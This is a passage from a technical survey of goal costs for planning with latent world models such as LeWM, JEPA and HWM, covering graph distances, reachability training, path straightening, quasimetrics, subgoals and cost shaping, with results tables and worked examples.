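In *Time-to-Goal*, Yu and Ye (2026) learn a new distance using only the order of frames in an episode. They train a small network to map latents to new vectors so that, for three frames in order, the first is closer to the second than to the third by at least a fixed margin. The planner's cost is the ordinary distance between these vectors. With a gradient-based planner and the world model frozen, average success across two mazes, Cube, and PushT rose from 32.7% to 63.0%. On Cube, they also halved the initial planning horizon, so the new cost may not account for all of that task's gain. Using only order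 avoids treating the recorded gap between frames as an exact distance, but when an episode wanders, the third frame can still be nearer to the first than the second is.

Even a nearly perfect ranking may not help much. For PushT, Li and colleagues trained a network to predict a distance between simulator states that combines the positions of the pusher and block with the block's angle. With goals 50 steps away, the predicted distance had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the real outcomes of sampled plans, compared with 0.49 for the L2 cost, but success rose only from 40% to 42%. Adding the L2 cost back, with both costs scaled to the same spread, raised success to 52.7%.

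The outcomes in that correlation are also distances between states. A plan that leaves the block close to its target can score well even if the pusher is on the wrong side of the block and has to move around it. Li and colleagues also point to prediction errors, contact and the search as reasons why the better ranking did not lead to more success.

### Measuring distance through a graph

The Neighborhood Graph Cost (NGC) of You et al. requires no training. It estimates distance along the curved surface that they think the latents lie near. NGC is the graph cost they also tested with exact predictions.

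Before planning, the method builds a graph:

1. Encode 5,000 frames, each from a different training episode. These latents are the graph's nodes.
2. Connect two nodes if each is among the other's 15 nearest. The length of the connection, or edge, is the straight-line distance between them.
3. If the graph falls into separate pieces, join the pieces by their shortest gaps.
4. Compute and store the length of the shortest path between every two nodes.

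During planning, the method connects the goal latent and each predicted final latent, each to its four nearest nodes. This gives 16 pairs of one node near the prediction and one near the goal. For each pair, the method adds the distance from the prediction to the first node, the length of the stored path between the nodes, and the distance from the second node to the goal. The smallest total is the cost. If the prediction and the goal are already close neighbours, the method uses the straight-line distance between them instead.

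On the road round the lake, for example, the goal is at angle 0, and the agent at 3.5 has to choose between 2.8 and 4.2. A graph over the road has a node every 0.5 radians from 0 to 4.5, with edges joining each node to the next and each candidate to its two nearest nodes. Neighbouring nodes are 0.495 apart in a straight line.

- From 2.8, the shortest route goes to the node at 2.5, a distance of 0.299, and then takes five edges to the goal. The total is 0.299 + 5 × 0.495 = 2.77.
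- From 4.2, it goes to the node at 4.0, a distance of 0.200, and then takes eight edges. The total is 0.200 + 8 × 0.495 = 4.16.

The planner now moves to 2.8, towards the goal.

You et al. tested NGC on 300 start-goal pairs for each task and offset, with three planner runs per pair. The middle column of results comes from a control that uses the same nodes but replaces the stored path between two nodes with a straight line.

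| Task | Goal offset | L2 cost | Same nodes, straight lines | NGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 25 | 91.4% | 86.6% | 99.8% |
| TwoRoom | 50 | 65.9% | 69.0% | 100% |
| TwoRoom | 75 | 27.3% | 41.3% | 94.6% |
| Reacher | 25 | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Reacher | 50 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Reacher | 100 | 80.6% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Cube | 25 | 47.6% | 44.1% | 57.9% |
| Cube | 50 | 42.7% | 40.9% | 53.1% |
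| Cube | 100 | 34.8% | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| PushT | 25 | 90.6% | 88.2% | 91.2% |
| PushT | 50 | 43.3% | 40.7% | 63.1% |
| PushT | 100 | 12.8% | 9.8% | 27.9% |

The control was necessary because NGC also penalises unfamiliar predictions. The path from a predicted latent far from every node starts with a long step to the graph, and this penalty could stop CEM from exploiting prediction errors. If this penalty explained the gains, the control would show them too. The control gained 14 points on TwoRoom at an offset of 75, but the paths through the graph added another 53. On Cube and PushT, the control did slightly worse than the L2 cost at every offset.

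NGC nearly solves TwoRoom and Reacher. On PushT with goals 100 steps away, it more than doubles the success rate but still fails to reach nearly three quarters of the goals. The gains were similar for two more training runs of LeWM. They were mostly similar with the released weights too, though success on the most distant PushT goals rose only from 12.2% to 20.3%. A CEM search takes at most 7% longer with NGC.

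### Shortcuts through the wall

A graph can put states in the wrong order if it contains an edge the agent cannot follow. Suppose the graph in the lake example also connects the node at 4.5 directly to the goal, 1.556 away across the water. The computed distance to the goal from 4.2 drops to 0.299 + 1.556 = 1.86, below the 2.77 from 2.8, and the planner heads for the far end of the road again.

You et al. found such edges on TwoRoom when they used fewer nodes or more neighbours. Both changes make edges longer, so some cross the wall. On one set of 100 pairs at an offset of 75, the default graph had no crossing edges and NGC succeeded 96% of the time. With half as many nodes, one edge crossed the wall and success fell to 73%. Connecting each node to up to 60 neighbours instead of 15 reduced success to 45%, which was still better than the 24% for the L2 cost.

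Halving the number of nodes also changes other things, so this comparison can't show that one edge caused the loss. A default-sized graph for another LeWM training run gives better evidence, because two of its edges happened to cross the wall. NGC solved 16% of the 33 pairs whose shortest path used those edges, and 96% of the other 67.

On TwoRoom, the researchers could find the bad edges by drawing the graph over the floor plan. Most tasks have no equivalent map, so a few false shortcuts could go unnoticed in a graph that works well on average.

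### Adding a state readout and limits on actions

A planner can also keep the latent distance and add a second check. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, were concerned that a planner can lower the latent distance with actions unlike any in the training data. In one PushT search, CEM found a plan with a latent cost of 4.40, below the 4.75 of the expert's plan, but its largest action was 2.3 times the expert's largest.

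Their method, LEAP, minimises

latent distance + 10 × state mismatch

A small network, trained on frames with known simulator states, estimates the state from each of the last two predicted latents. The mismatch is the average squared difference between those estimates and the goal state. Neither term can be negative, so a plan has a low total only if both are low.

LEAP also replaces CEM. A policy trained on demonstrations proposes a plan, and the planner refines it by following the gradient of the total cost. It then clips each action to a fixed range, recomputes the cost and picks the best of the refined plans.

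With goals 25 steps away and 100 trials per task, LEAP averaged 94.8% success across PushT, Cube, Reacher and TwoRoom, compared with 77.5% for LeWM with CEM. Most of the improvement came from changes to the planner rather than the new cost. In an earlier round of 50 trials per task, CEM averaged 77.0%, while LEAP's planner averaged 91.0% using the latent distance alone. Adding the state readout to the cost raised the average by another 5.5 points, to 96.5%. The initial 14-point gain reflects the combined effect of the proposed plans, the gradient search and the action limits. Pham and Bera did not test the action limits separately.

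Planning with the state readout alone works poorly. It reached 96% of goals on TwoRoom but only 34% on PushT and 22% on Reacher, and averaged 52.0% over the four tasks. The balance between the terms also matters. Lowering the weight on the mismatch from 10 to 3 or 1 cut success on Reacher to 68%, below the 86% for latent distance alone. LEAP needs the goal as a list of numbers as well as an image, so it is less convenient than a method that needs only the image.

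### Scoring predictions instead of real frames

Singh's step network was trained on encodings of real frames, but during planning it scores latents produced by the predictor. If the predictions are slightly off, the network may receive inputs unlike its training data, and CEM will favour any that the network scores too low.

With Singh's own LeWM, whose predictor is fairly accurate, replacing real latents with predicted ones raised the network's average error only from 12.5 frames to 12.9. With the weights that Maes and colleagues released, whose prediction error is about three and a half times as large, the same change raised it from 10.4 frames to 18.0.

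Singh therefore retrained the network on both real and predicted latents, running the predictor on recorded actions to produce the predicted ones. The network's error on predicted latents fell to 8.2 frames, only 11% above its error on real ones. But with the released weights, the planner still succeeded in only 34% of attempts on goals 100 steps away, compared with 70% when it used decoded positions and 14% when it used the L2 cost.

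Singh's explanation is that a network extrapolates badly when predictions drift, while a linear formula's error grows gradually. If a predicted latent is off by a vector e, the linear formula misplaces the dot by the same amount wherever the latent lies. A neural network's error can be small in one region and very large in another that its training data did not cover.

The retrained network had a lower average error than the network that succeeded in 98% of attempts with the other model, so average error can't be the whole problem. The retraining used only recorded actions, whereas CEM tries thousands of unrecorded sequences and keeps those with the lowest scores. A few plans with badly underestimated distances could mislead the search without raising the average error much. If so, the training data would also need predictions for the kinds of plans CEM tries.

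Some nonlinear costs can work with the released weights. Under a different protocol, You and colleagues used NGC to raise TwoRoom success with the same weights from 28.0% to 95.1% at an offset of 75. NGC's cost grows as a prediction moves away from the graph, so a strange latent is less likely to get a low score by accident.

Another way to choose the training data is to collect it with the planner. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) start the agent close to the goal, where the plain latent distance works. They record its attempts and train a small network, called an adapter, to transform the latents so that later frames of a successful attempt have a lower cost than earlier ones. The planner then uses the adapted cost from starting points farther away, and the cycle repeats. They also take some comparisons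 from failed attempts.

On DotWall, a two-room task like TwoRoom, success rose from 54% to 98% of 50 attempts, and on PointMaze it rose from 82% to 96%. With the wall and door moved, the adapted cost correctly ordered 85.8% of pairs of positions by path length, against 71.9% for the original. The method needs thousands of attempts, a signal that the agent has reached the goal, and a way to place the agent where training requires. Its training includes states that the planner visits, but the adapter still learns from real frames, so the mismatch that Singh found could affect it if the predictor were poor.

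*Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* (2026) keeps the faulty distance but changes the planning cost during the attempt, based on where the agent has already been. An agent that keeps returning to the same spurious basin can then leave it without extra training. But knowing where the agent has been doesn't show the way to the goal, so the planner still needs the original distance for direction.

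### Contact and moves that cannot be undone

NGC's remaining failures are mostly on tasks where the agent moves an object. Its rank correlation with physical distance is 0.94 on TwoRoom and 0.99 on Reacher, but 0.75 on Cube and 0.55 on PushT. Many of these failures remain even with exact predictions.

You and colleagues suspect that contact is part of the reason, since the graph may have a short edge between a state where the gripper is near the cube and one where it holds the cube. A new cost can't easily separate two states that the encoder has placed close together. A network trained on step counts might assign them a larger distance, but only if their latents differ enough for the network to distinguish them.

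Some moves are also much easier in one direction. PushT's pusher cannot grip, so it might push the block into a corner in 5 steps but need 45 to get it out. NGC's edges have no direction, so it assigns the same distance both ways. Suppose that distance is 25, the average of the two. If the goal is in the open, the planner will prefer having the block in the corner, 45 steps from the goal, to having it somewhere 30 steps away with an assigned distance of 30.

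Singh's step network has the same limitation by design, and the labels for TRM do not depend on which frame came first. In Yu and Ye's method, the training examples compare distances from an early frame to later ones, while the planner needs distances from different states to a fixed goal. One can stand in for the other only if the trip takes about as long in both directions. A distance that depends on direction could represent the difference. Li and colleagues cite reinforcement-learning methods that learn such distances, known as quasimetrics, but do not include one in their own experiments.

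## Can the model be trained, or the goal divided, so that plain distance works?

Training the model differently can separate states that a frozen encoder places too close together, so the planner can keep using the plain distance between latents. DA-LeWM does this with two extra training heads. Another option is to keep the same distance measure and give the planner goals that are near enough for that measure to be reliable.

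### Training the distance to count steps

In reinforcement learning, a goal-conditioned value function V(s, g) is the highest total reward an agent can collect on its way from state s to goal g. If the agent receives −1 for every step it spends away from the goal, −V is the true distance to the goal, measured as the fewest steps the agent needs to reach it.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, train an encoder E so that the latent distance equals −V:

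V(s, g) = −‖E(s) − E(g)‖

(JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is the family of encoder-and-predictor models to which LeWM belongs.) The recordings don't contain the true number of steps, so the training compares neighbouring states. If s′ is the state recorded after s, the goal should be one step further from s than from s′. The error for that step is

x = −1 + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g)

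where γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. Training minimises x², multiplied by τ when x is positive and by 1 − τ when it is negative, with τ close to 1. A positive x means that the recorded step brought the agent closer to the goal than the current estimate implies. Good steps therefore change the estimate a lot and bad ones hardly at all. Statisticians call this expectile regression.

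In the earlier example, recordings take either 10 or 30 steps from A to B, and a squared error gives a distance of 20. If the two kinds of recording diverge after the first step, then with τ = 0.95, and ignoring γ, the loss gives a distance of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 30 = 11, so the recordings in which the agent wandered have little effect. This loss also links states one step at a time, so it can combine parts of different recordings into a route that no single recording followed.

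The disadvantage is that the loss is biased towards optimism in random environments, because a lucky step looks like a good choice. Destrade and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

The method was tested on a two-room task with random wall and door positions, and on small mazes with layouts the model had not seen. The models were trained on 1,000 random trajectories per dataset.

| How the encoder learned | Two rooms, short steps | Two rooms, long steps | Mazes |
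|---|---|---|---|
| By prediction, with a penalty against collapse | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| By value, with plain distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| By value, with a distance that depends on direction | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| By value, with a distance that depends on direction, and prediction together | 61% | 85% | 43% |

Training for value with plain distance helped in the two rooms but not in the mazes, where a difference of 5 points is only 4 of the 80 attempts. The version with a directional distance did best everywhere. Both versions trained the encoder for value first and the predictor afterwards. Training the encoder and predictor together lowered the directional version's success by 10 to 20 points. This may be because the losses conflict, since moving all the latents closer together reduces the prediction error but makes the distance between them a worse estimate of the step count.

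Even a perfectly learned value flattens far from the goal. A goal n steps away has a distance of (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), so one more step adds γⁿ. With γ = 0.98, an extra step adds 0.82 when the goal is 10 steps away but 0.13 when it is 100 steps away, so a small error can put two distant states in the wrong order. Destrade and colleagues also point out that training samples sparsely cover pairs of states and goals that are far apart. The method needs no rewards or labels, but it needs recordings that cover the whole environment.

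### Training for reachability within a budget

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds RC-aux to LeWM's training. In RC-aux, a small network R(z, z′, h) estimates whether the agent can get from latent z to latent z′ within h steps, which is a simpler question than how many steps separate the two states. The network's errors also change the encoder, and therefore the latents.

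The labels come from recordings. If two frames are 12 steps apart, the pair counts as reachable for a budget of 15 and unreachable for a budget of 8. Li, Li and colleagues call these unreachable cases temporal hard negatives. Without them, a pair would be a positive example whenever both frames came from the same recording and a negative one otherwise, so the network could get every label right without using the budget.

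RC-aux also trains the predictor over several steps at a time instead of one. It feeds each prediction back into the model, as the planner does, and penalises the error at every step.

The planner can use R as well as the reshaped latents. It then minimises

squared latent distance × (1 − λR)

where R is the highest estimate, at any point along the predicted path, that the agent can still reach the goal in the steps that remain. (A small minimum keeps the factor above zero.) With λ = 0.85, a plan with a distance of 10 and an R of 0.9 costs 2.35, while a plan with a distance of 4 and an R of 0.1 costs 3.66, so the planner picks the first. If the goal lies beyond the horizon, R should be close to zero for every candidate. The planner is then back to plain distance.

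To rule out a benefit from longer training alone, Li, Li and colleagues compared RC-aux with a LeWM that had also trained further.

| Task | LeWM, trained further | RC-aux |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 52.8% | 83.6% |
| TwoRoom | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| Reacher | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Cube | 72.8% | 76.0% |
| PushT | 91.2% | 90.8% |

The improvements on Reacher and Cube are smaller than the variation between groups of test episodes, so only Wall and TwoRoom show a clear gain.

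A further experiment used plain distance for planning throughout. On Wall, the multi-step prediction loss alone raised success from 52.8% to 69.6%, more than the reachability loss alone, which raised it to 60.0%. Using both raised it to 74.8%. The reachability loss helped more on TwoRoom, where success was 84.8% for the control, 86.4% with prediction alone, 92.4% with reachability alone and 93.2% with both. On Reacher, the RC-aux model reached only 81.2% with plain distance, so the gain on that task depends on using R in the planner.

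RC-aux trains on the same kind of recordings as LeWM, but it replaces one proxy with another, and its labels can make reachable states look unreachable in two ways. As with TRM, the gap between two frames can overstate the number of steps needed. The labels also treat every frame from a different recording as unreachable, including frames that show the dot one step away.

### Straightening the path

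You and colleagues traced LeWM's spurious basins to a surface that bends back on itself. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, penalise such bends during training. From three successive latents they compute two steps, v₁ = z₂ − z₁ and v₂ = z₃ − z₂, and add this term to the loss:

1 − (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

It is 0 when the second step continues in the direction of the first, 1 when it turns at a right angle and 2 when it goes straight back.

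Along a straight path, the distance between two latents is the sum of the step lengths between them, so it grows with every step, but along a bent path it is less than that sum. Suppose a path has 20 steps of length 1, each turned from the last by the same angle in the same plane. The two ends are 19.6 apart with turns of 2 degrees and 11.3 apart with turns of 10 degrees. With turns of 18 degrees, the path closes and the distance is 0. The penalty for an 18-degree turn is only 0.05, so small bends at each step can still produce a spurious basin. The penalty also doesn't depend on step length, so distances along a straight path put the states in the right order but may not match the number of steps between them.

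In a maze, Wang, Bounou and colleagues mapped the latent distance from every position to a target. After straightening, the map closely matched the shortest path lengths, even though the recorded agents had taken inefficient routes. Success also rose, averaged over three sets of 50 tests, for a planner that follows the gradient and replans after every step. They used two encoders, one trained from scratch and one that added a trainable layer to DINOv2, a ready-made vision network.

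| Task and distance to the goal | From scratch | From scratch, straightened | DINOv2 | DINOv2, straightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, up to 25 steps | 6.7% | 100% | 90.7% | 100% |
| U-shaped maze, up to 25 | 66.0% | 98.7% | 81.3% | 100% |
| Medium maze, up to 25 | 57.3% | 99.3% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| PushT, up to 25 | 70.7% | 91.3% | 78.7% | 85.3% |
| Medium maze, 50 | 48.0% | 98.7% | 72.0% | 88.0% |
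| PushT, 50 | 29.3% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 24.0% |

The 93-point gain on Wall is weak evidence about a typical model, because the encoder without the penalty had unusually curved latents there and hardly worked. The maze results at 50 steps are more informative, because the distance has to measure progress over a long stretch. On PushT at 50 steps, straightening made no clear difference, which Wang, Bounou and colleagues attribute to prediction errors that build up over the longer plan.

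Straightening can also help a gradient planner without changing the order of any states. Suppose the latent follows z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t, where a_t is the action and the matrix A differs from the identity by at most ε. Wang, Bounou and colleagues prove that, for a plan of K steps, the ratio between the cost's steepest and shallowest curvature is at most

κ(B)² × ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))^(2(K − 1))

where κ(B) measures how unevenly actions move the latent. For K = 25, the second factor is 2.6 when ε is 0.01 and about 15,000 when ε is 0.1. A high ratio slows gradient descent, because a stride short enough for the steepest direction makes almost no progress in the shallowest. CEM, which uses no gradients, also succeeded more often after straightening, so easier descent is probably not the whole explanation.

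Straight paths alone don't make a model good at planning. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) compares LeWM with models whose training also aligns the latents with the physical state. On Cube, LeWM had the straightest paths but a lower success rate. Still, *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) reports that adding the straightening penalty to LeWM improves planning, most clearly on Cube and TwoRoom.

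In some layouts, an encoder can make the straight-line distance between latents approximate path length but not match it exactly. In a square corridor around a pillar, for example, neighbouring corners might be 1 apart and opposite corners 2 apart by either route. For an exact match, the latents of two opposite corners must be 2 apart, and the latent of each remaining corner must be 1 from both. Only the midpoint meets that condition, so the remaining two corners would share a latent even though they are 2 apart.

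### Moves that are hard to undo

Training cannot make a norm represent a trip that takes longer in one direction than the other, because ‖a − b‖ always equals ‖b − a‖. For the block that takes 5 steps to push into a corner and 45 to free, any single number is wrong by 20 steps or more in at least one direction. If the block can never come out, the true cost of freeing it is infinite, and no finite number can represent that. Wang, Bounou and colleagues acknowledge that their symmetric cost may work poorly when moves are irreversible.

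A *quasimetric* removes this restriction. It is a function d that is zero from a state to itself, positive between different states, and satisfies the triangle inequality

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

but d(x, y) may differ from d(y, x). The smallest number of steps between states has these properties. It satisfies the triangle inequality because travelling through y is one of the ways to get from x to z, so the shortest way can't be longer.

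One simple formula adds up only the increases in each coordinate:

d(x, y) = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)

The block in the open could have the latent (0, 45), and the block in the corner the latent (5, 0). From the open to the corner, only the first number increases, so the distance is 5. The distance back is 45, because only the second number increases.

*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) introduces a reinforcement-learning method that restricts the network to quasimetrics. The optimal value function for reaching goals has this structure, so the restriction excludes functions that could not be correct. The method has theoretical guarantees of recovering the optimal value, and it learned from less data on several benchmarks, with both images and exact states as input.

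Destrade and colleagues applied the idea to planning with a world model. Their directional distance, a quasimetric, also beat plain distance in tasks where the true cost is the same in both directions, so its advantage there can't come from representing one-way moves. They suggest that it makes the network more expressive. They did not test it on a task like PushT, where direction should matter most.

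RC-aux's network R also distinguishes direction, since it takes the start and the target in order. When planning used plain distance, training with R scored 93.2% on TwoRoom and 74.8% on Wall, compared with 87.6% and 63.6% for training a network to predict a directed number of steps. But plain distance is symmetric, so only a planner that uses R directly can take direction into account.

A directional cost also needs recordings of movement in the difficult direction. If no recorded agent frees the block from the corner, the data can't show whether freeing it takes 45 steps or is impossible.

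### Giving the planner nearer goals

LeWM's plain distance is already good enough for many nearby goals. On TwoRoom, 25-step trips succeeded 94% of the time, while Singh's planner succeeded on 26% of 100-step trips. If a 100-step trip were divided into four 25-step stages, each with a 94% chance of success independent of the others, the whole trip would succeed 0.94⁴ = 78% of the time. The intermediate goals, or subgoals, would have to lie on a workable route.

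Subgoals matter most when the agent must first move away from the goal. Suppose a robot must move a cup along a line from 0 cm to 30 cm. Its hand starts at 20 cm and should end at 30 cm with the cup. Let the distance to the goal be the hand's distance from 30 cm plus the cup's distance from 30 cm, so it starts at 10 + 30 = 40 cm.

Moving the hand straight to 30 cm lowers the cost to 30 but leaves the cup behind. Fetching the cup first raises the cost to 60, and carrying it back brings the cost below 30 only after the cup has travelled more than 15 cm. A planner that can't look that far ahead sends the hand to 30 cm and stops.

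If the planner is first given a picture of the hand gripping the cup at 0 cm, the cost starts at 20 and falls steadily to 0. Once the hand has the cup, the planner switches to the final picture, and the cost falls steadily from 60 to 0. Both stages use the same formula, and the planner never has to accept an increase.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports trials of this approach on real robot arms in two laboratories. The planner measures the distance between predicted and goal features from V-JEPA-2-AC. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied three goal pictures, showing the object in the robot's grip, near its destination and in place. The robot worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. In 10 trials per object in each laboratory, it succeeded 80% of the time with a cup and 65% with a box. The researchers did not test the same task without subgoals, which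 the paper leaves to future work on longer plans.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) makes that comparison and introduces HWM, a planner that generates its own subgoals. Each result comes from 50 trials, five for each of ten combinations of start and goal.

| Planner | Subgoal | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA-2-AC | None | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA-2-AC | One picture of the grasp, prepared by a person | 80% | 80% |
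| HWM | Predicted | 70% | 60% |
| HWM | One picture of the grasp, prepared by a person | 80% | 80% |

Adding one picture raised the ordinary planner's success rate from 0% to 80% with the same model and distance, so both were good enough for each half of the task. The picture isn't enough by itself, since Octo, a robot policy that doesn't plan, succeeded in only 20% and 10% of trials with it.

### Predicting the subgoals

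HWM adds a second predictor that takes longer steps through the same latent space. It works like this:

1. A network compresses each stretch of recorded actions into a short list of numbers, called a macro-action. The robot version uses four numbers.
2. The high-level predictor learns to forecast the latent at the end of a stretch from the latent at its start and the macro-action.
3. During planning, CEM searches for the macro-actions whose final predicted latent is closest to the goal.
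4. The first latent predicted along that plan becomes the subgoal, and an ordinary planner looks for the actions that bring the robot closest to it.
5. The robot carries out the first part of the plan, and both planners start again from the new image.

The high-level planner still minimises distance to the goal, but its plan can span the whole task and end at the goal. The planner measures distance only at the end of the plan, so the detour to fetch the cup, which comes in the middle, doesn't count against it. The distance only has to be lower for plans that reach the goal than for plans that don't.

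The gains also appear in simulation. With DINO-WM on PushT, success for goals 75 steps away rose from 17% to 61%. With PLDM, success in the maze tests with the most distant goals rose from 44% to 83%. Enlarging the ordinary model to the size of the two-level one did not improve results and often made them worse. Part of the benefit comes from better forecasts, because one long step replaces many short ones. On robot recordings, the high-level predictor was more accurate than the ordinary one for forecasts 1.5 seconds or more ahead, but less accurate for forecasts up to 1 second ahead.

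HWM needs no labels, but its recordings must be long enough to contain several stretches. It also gives the low-level planner a new proxy, the distance to a predicted latent. That latent may not match any state the agent can reach in time, or even any real state.

### When generated subgoals mislead

*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure when a similar high-level planner was added to a frozen LeWM. On PushT, the extra level made the results worse at every distance.

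| Goal offset | LeWM | With subgoals | With subgoals from a restricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 94.0% | 89.3% | not given |
| 50 | 52.7% | 38.7% | 48.7% |
| 75 | 18.0% | 15.3% | 32.7% |

When the subgoals were true future latents from the recording, success at an offset of 50 was 73.3%. LeWM could therefore follow good subgoals, and the main problem was the subgoals that the high-level search produced.

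Caselli and colleagues predicted two subgoals in a row and compared them with the recorded latents. With the recorded agent's own macro-actions, the squared error was 0.081 for the first subgoal and 0.216 for the second. With the macro-actions that CEM chose, it was 0.347 and 0.011. The end point predicted for CEM's macro-actions nearly matched the recorded one, and was closer to it than the end point predicted for the actions that really led there. But CEM's first subgoal, which is the one the low-level planner receives, was far from the recorded route. A different route could in principle be just as good, but decoded images of these subgoals were blurred and did not show reachable positions.

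This is Goodhart's law at the higher level of planning. CEM can pick any list of numbers as a macro-action, including lists that no real sequence of actions would produce, and the high-level predictor was never trained on those. The restricted search in the last column starts from macro-actions taken from recordings and tries only small changes to them. It more than doubled success at an offset of 75 but left the planner slightly below plain LeWM at an offset of 50.

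At distance 50, success rose further, to 64.0%, when the planner chose its subgoals once at the start and pursued them in order instead of choosing again as it went. At distance 75, the same change lowered success from 32.7% to 22.0%, presumably because the planner couldn't correct a bad sequence. Caselli and colleagues report results for the best settings they found in a search for each method and distance, so all the rates are probably somewhat too high.

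HWM did much better on the same task. One difference is that it limits each number in a macro-action to nearly the range seen in training. Another is that it used a larger model, DINO-WM. Caselli and colleagues warn against reading their own result as a general limit of hierarchy.

### A separate latent space for each level

HWM uses one latent space for both levels, so any flaw in the distance also affects its high-level planner. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own encoder and trains all the levels together. Each higher level takes the latents of the one below as input and predicts twice as far ahead per step. Its encoder tends to keep information that is still predictable over that longer step and drop the rest.

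In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze. Its legs swing back and forth many times while its position changes slowly. The higher levels lost much of the information about the legs but kept the position, so their distances depend more on where the robot is. When mapped for one trained model, the higher levels' distances changed more gradually along the corridors, which gives a planner a better signal of progress.

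Success in AntMaze rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three. In this maze, the planner needed both the nearer goals and the more suitable distance. When Zhang and colleagues trained a three-level version whose levels shared one latent space, as HWM's do, it achieved little more than half of H-JEPA's success. A planner that used the top level's distance without dividing the task reached 22%.

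The separate spaces helped less on other tasks. They improved results moderately on Cube and did about as well as a shared space on PushT and in a four-room navigation task. In the manipulation recordings, the fastest and slowest parts of the state change at similar rates, so the higher levels discarded little.

Dropping information introduces another proxy. Each planner below the top compares its predictions with subgoals in the latent space of the level above, so a detail that the second level drops has no effect on the planning objective at any level. This is harmless when the goal is a place in a maze, but the planner would struggle if the goal were a particular leg position.

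Models with more levels also need longer episodes, because each training clip must fit inside one episode. PushT episodes are short, so the three-level model could train on only 58% of the transitions available to LeWM, and the four-level model on 14%. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the two-level model matched or beat LeWM on PushT while the three-level model did badly even with the largest search.

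## What does changing the shape of the cost do?

Engineers can change the formula that turns distances into a score without changing the planner's encoder, predictor or learned distance. They square distances, cap them, flatten them far from the goal or add them up over a plan. The effect depends on how the planner uses the score.

### Rescaling a terminal cost

Most rescalings of the cost have no effect on LeWM's default planner, CEM. CEM uses the cost only to rank candidates, and a strictly increasing function f preserves their ranking because f(Cᵢ) < f(Cⱼ) exactly when Cᵢ < Cⱼ. The planner therefore keeps the same elites, fits the same distribution to them and, given the same random draws, returns the same plan. This applies to squares, square roots, logarithms and the *saturating cost* 1 − exp(−d²/2), which is close to 0 near the goal and levels off at 1 far away.

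Rescaling therefore can't repair an order reversal. Singh found that latent distance on TwoRoom falls beyond about 120 units, and any increasing function of it falls there too. On the road round the lake, no function of the chord would work, increasing or not, because the chord is 1.414 at both 1.57 and 4.71 radians. Every such function gives these two states the same cost, although one is three times as far from the goal by road.

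A hard cap does change the ranking, because it creates ties. If the chord is capped at 1.4, all states beyond about 1.55 radians have the same cost. An agent at 3.5 radians then has no reason to retreat or advance, so it wanders. That may still be better than following a misleading cost. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, random scores worked about as well as scores based on closeness to the goal.

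Ties can also arise by accident. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 − exp(−d²/2) rounds to exactly 1 once d exceeds about 5.9. In Singh's model, even positions less than 20 units apart had latents 15.9 apart on average, so most candidates would tie. To avoid this, the designer has to divide d by a width that suits the latent space.

Switching to a different norm can change which predicted latent is closest to the goal, not just rescale the distances. Suppose two predicted latents differ from the goal latent by (3, 0) and (2, 2). The first is closer by the sum of absolute differences (3 versus 4), but the second is closer by squared Euclidean distance (8 versus 9).

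### Adding up the steps

The shape of the cost starts to matter when the planner adds costs over several steps. Suppose plan A puts the agent at distances 4, 4 and 0 from the goal after its three steps, and plan B puts it at 3, 3 and 3.

| Score | Plan A | Plan B | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last distance only | 0 | 3 | A |
| Sum of distances | 8 | 9 | A |
| Sum of squared distances | 32 | 27 | B |
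| Sum of saturating costs | 2.00 | 2.97 | A |

Squaring each distance before adding gives a different result from squaring the total. It increases the contribution of A's two steps at distance 4 so much that reaching the goal no longer makes up for them.

More generally, compare a plan that spends m of its n steps at distance D and the rest at the goal with one that stays at distance s throughout. If the planner raises each distance to the power p and adds up the results, the first plan is cheaper when

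m/n < (s/D)^p

For A and B, this means 2/3 < 0.75^p, which holds when p is below about 1.41. The higher the power, the more a running cost penalises a detour that first leads away from the goal.

With a saturating cost, every state far from the goal costs about 1, so the sum is close to the number of predicted states outside the goal. This ranks plans that reach the goal and stay there by how soon they arrive, as the true cost should. But if every candidate stops well short of the goal, they all cost nearly the same. The small differences between them depend mostly on how close each plan gets to the goal at its nearest point, as measured by the same learned distance, so a spurious basin in that distance can still attract the search.

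A planner can also need longer plans with a running cost than with a terminal one. If the agent is back on the lake road at 3.5 radians and can move up to 0.7 radians per step, the goal is five steps away. The table compares advancing at full speed with retreating to the far end and staying there. Each cell gives the cost of advancing, then the cost of retreating.

| Steps in the plan | Last chord | Sum of chords | Sum of squared chords |
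|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.29 against 1.41 | 4.99 against 4.55 | 8.55 against 6.98 |
| 4 | 0.69 against 1.41 | 5.68 against 5.97 | 9.02 against 8.98 |
| 5 | 0 against 1.41 | 5.68 against 7.38 | 9.02 against 10.98 |

With the terminal cost, three steps are enough for advancing to have the lower cost. The sum of chords needs four steps and the sum of squares needs five, because both include the long chords that the agent passes on its way.

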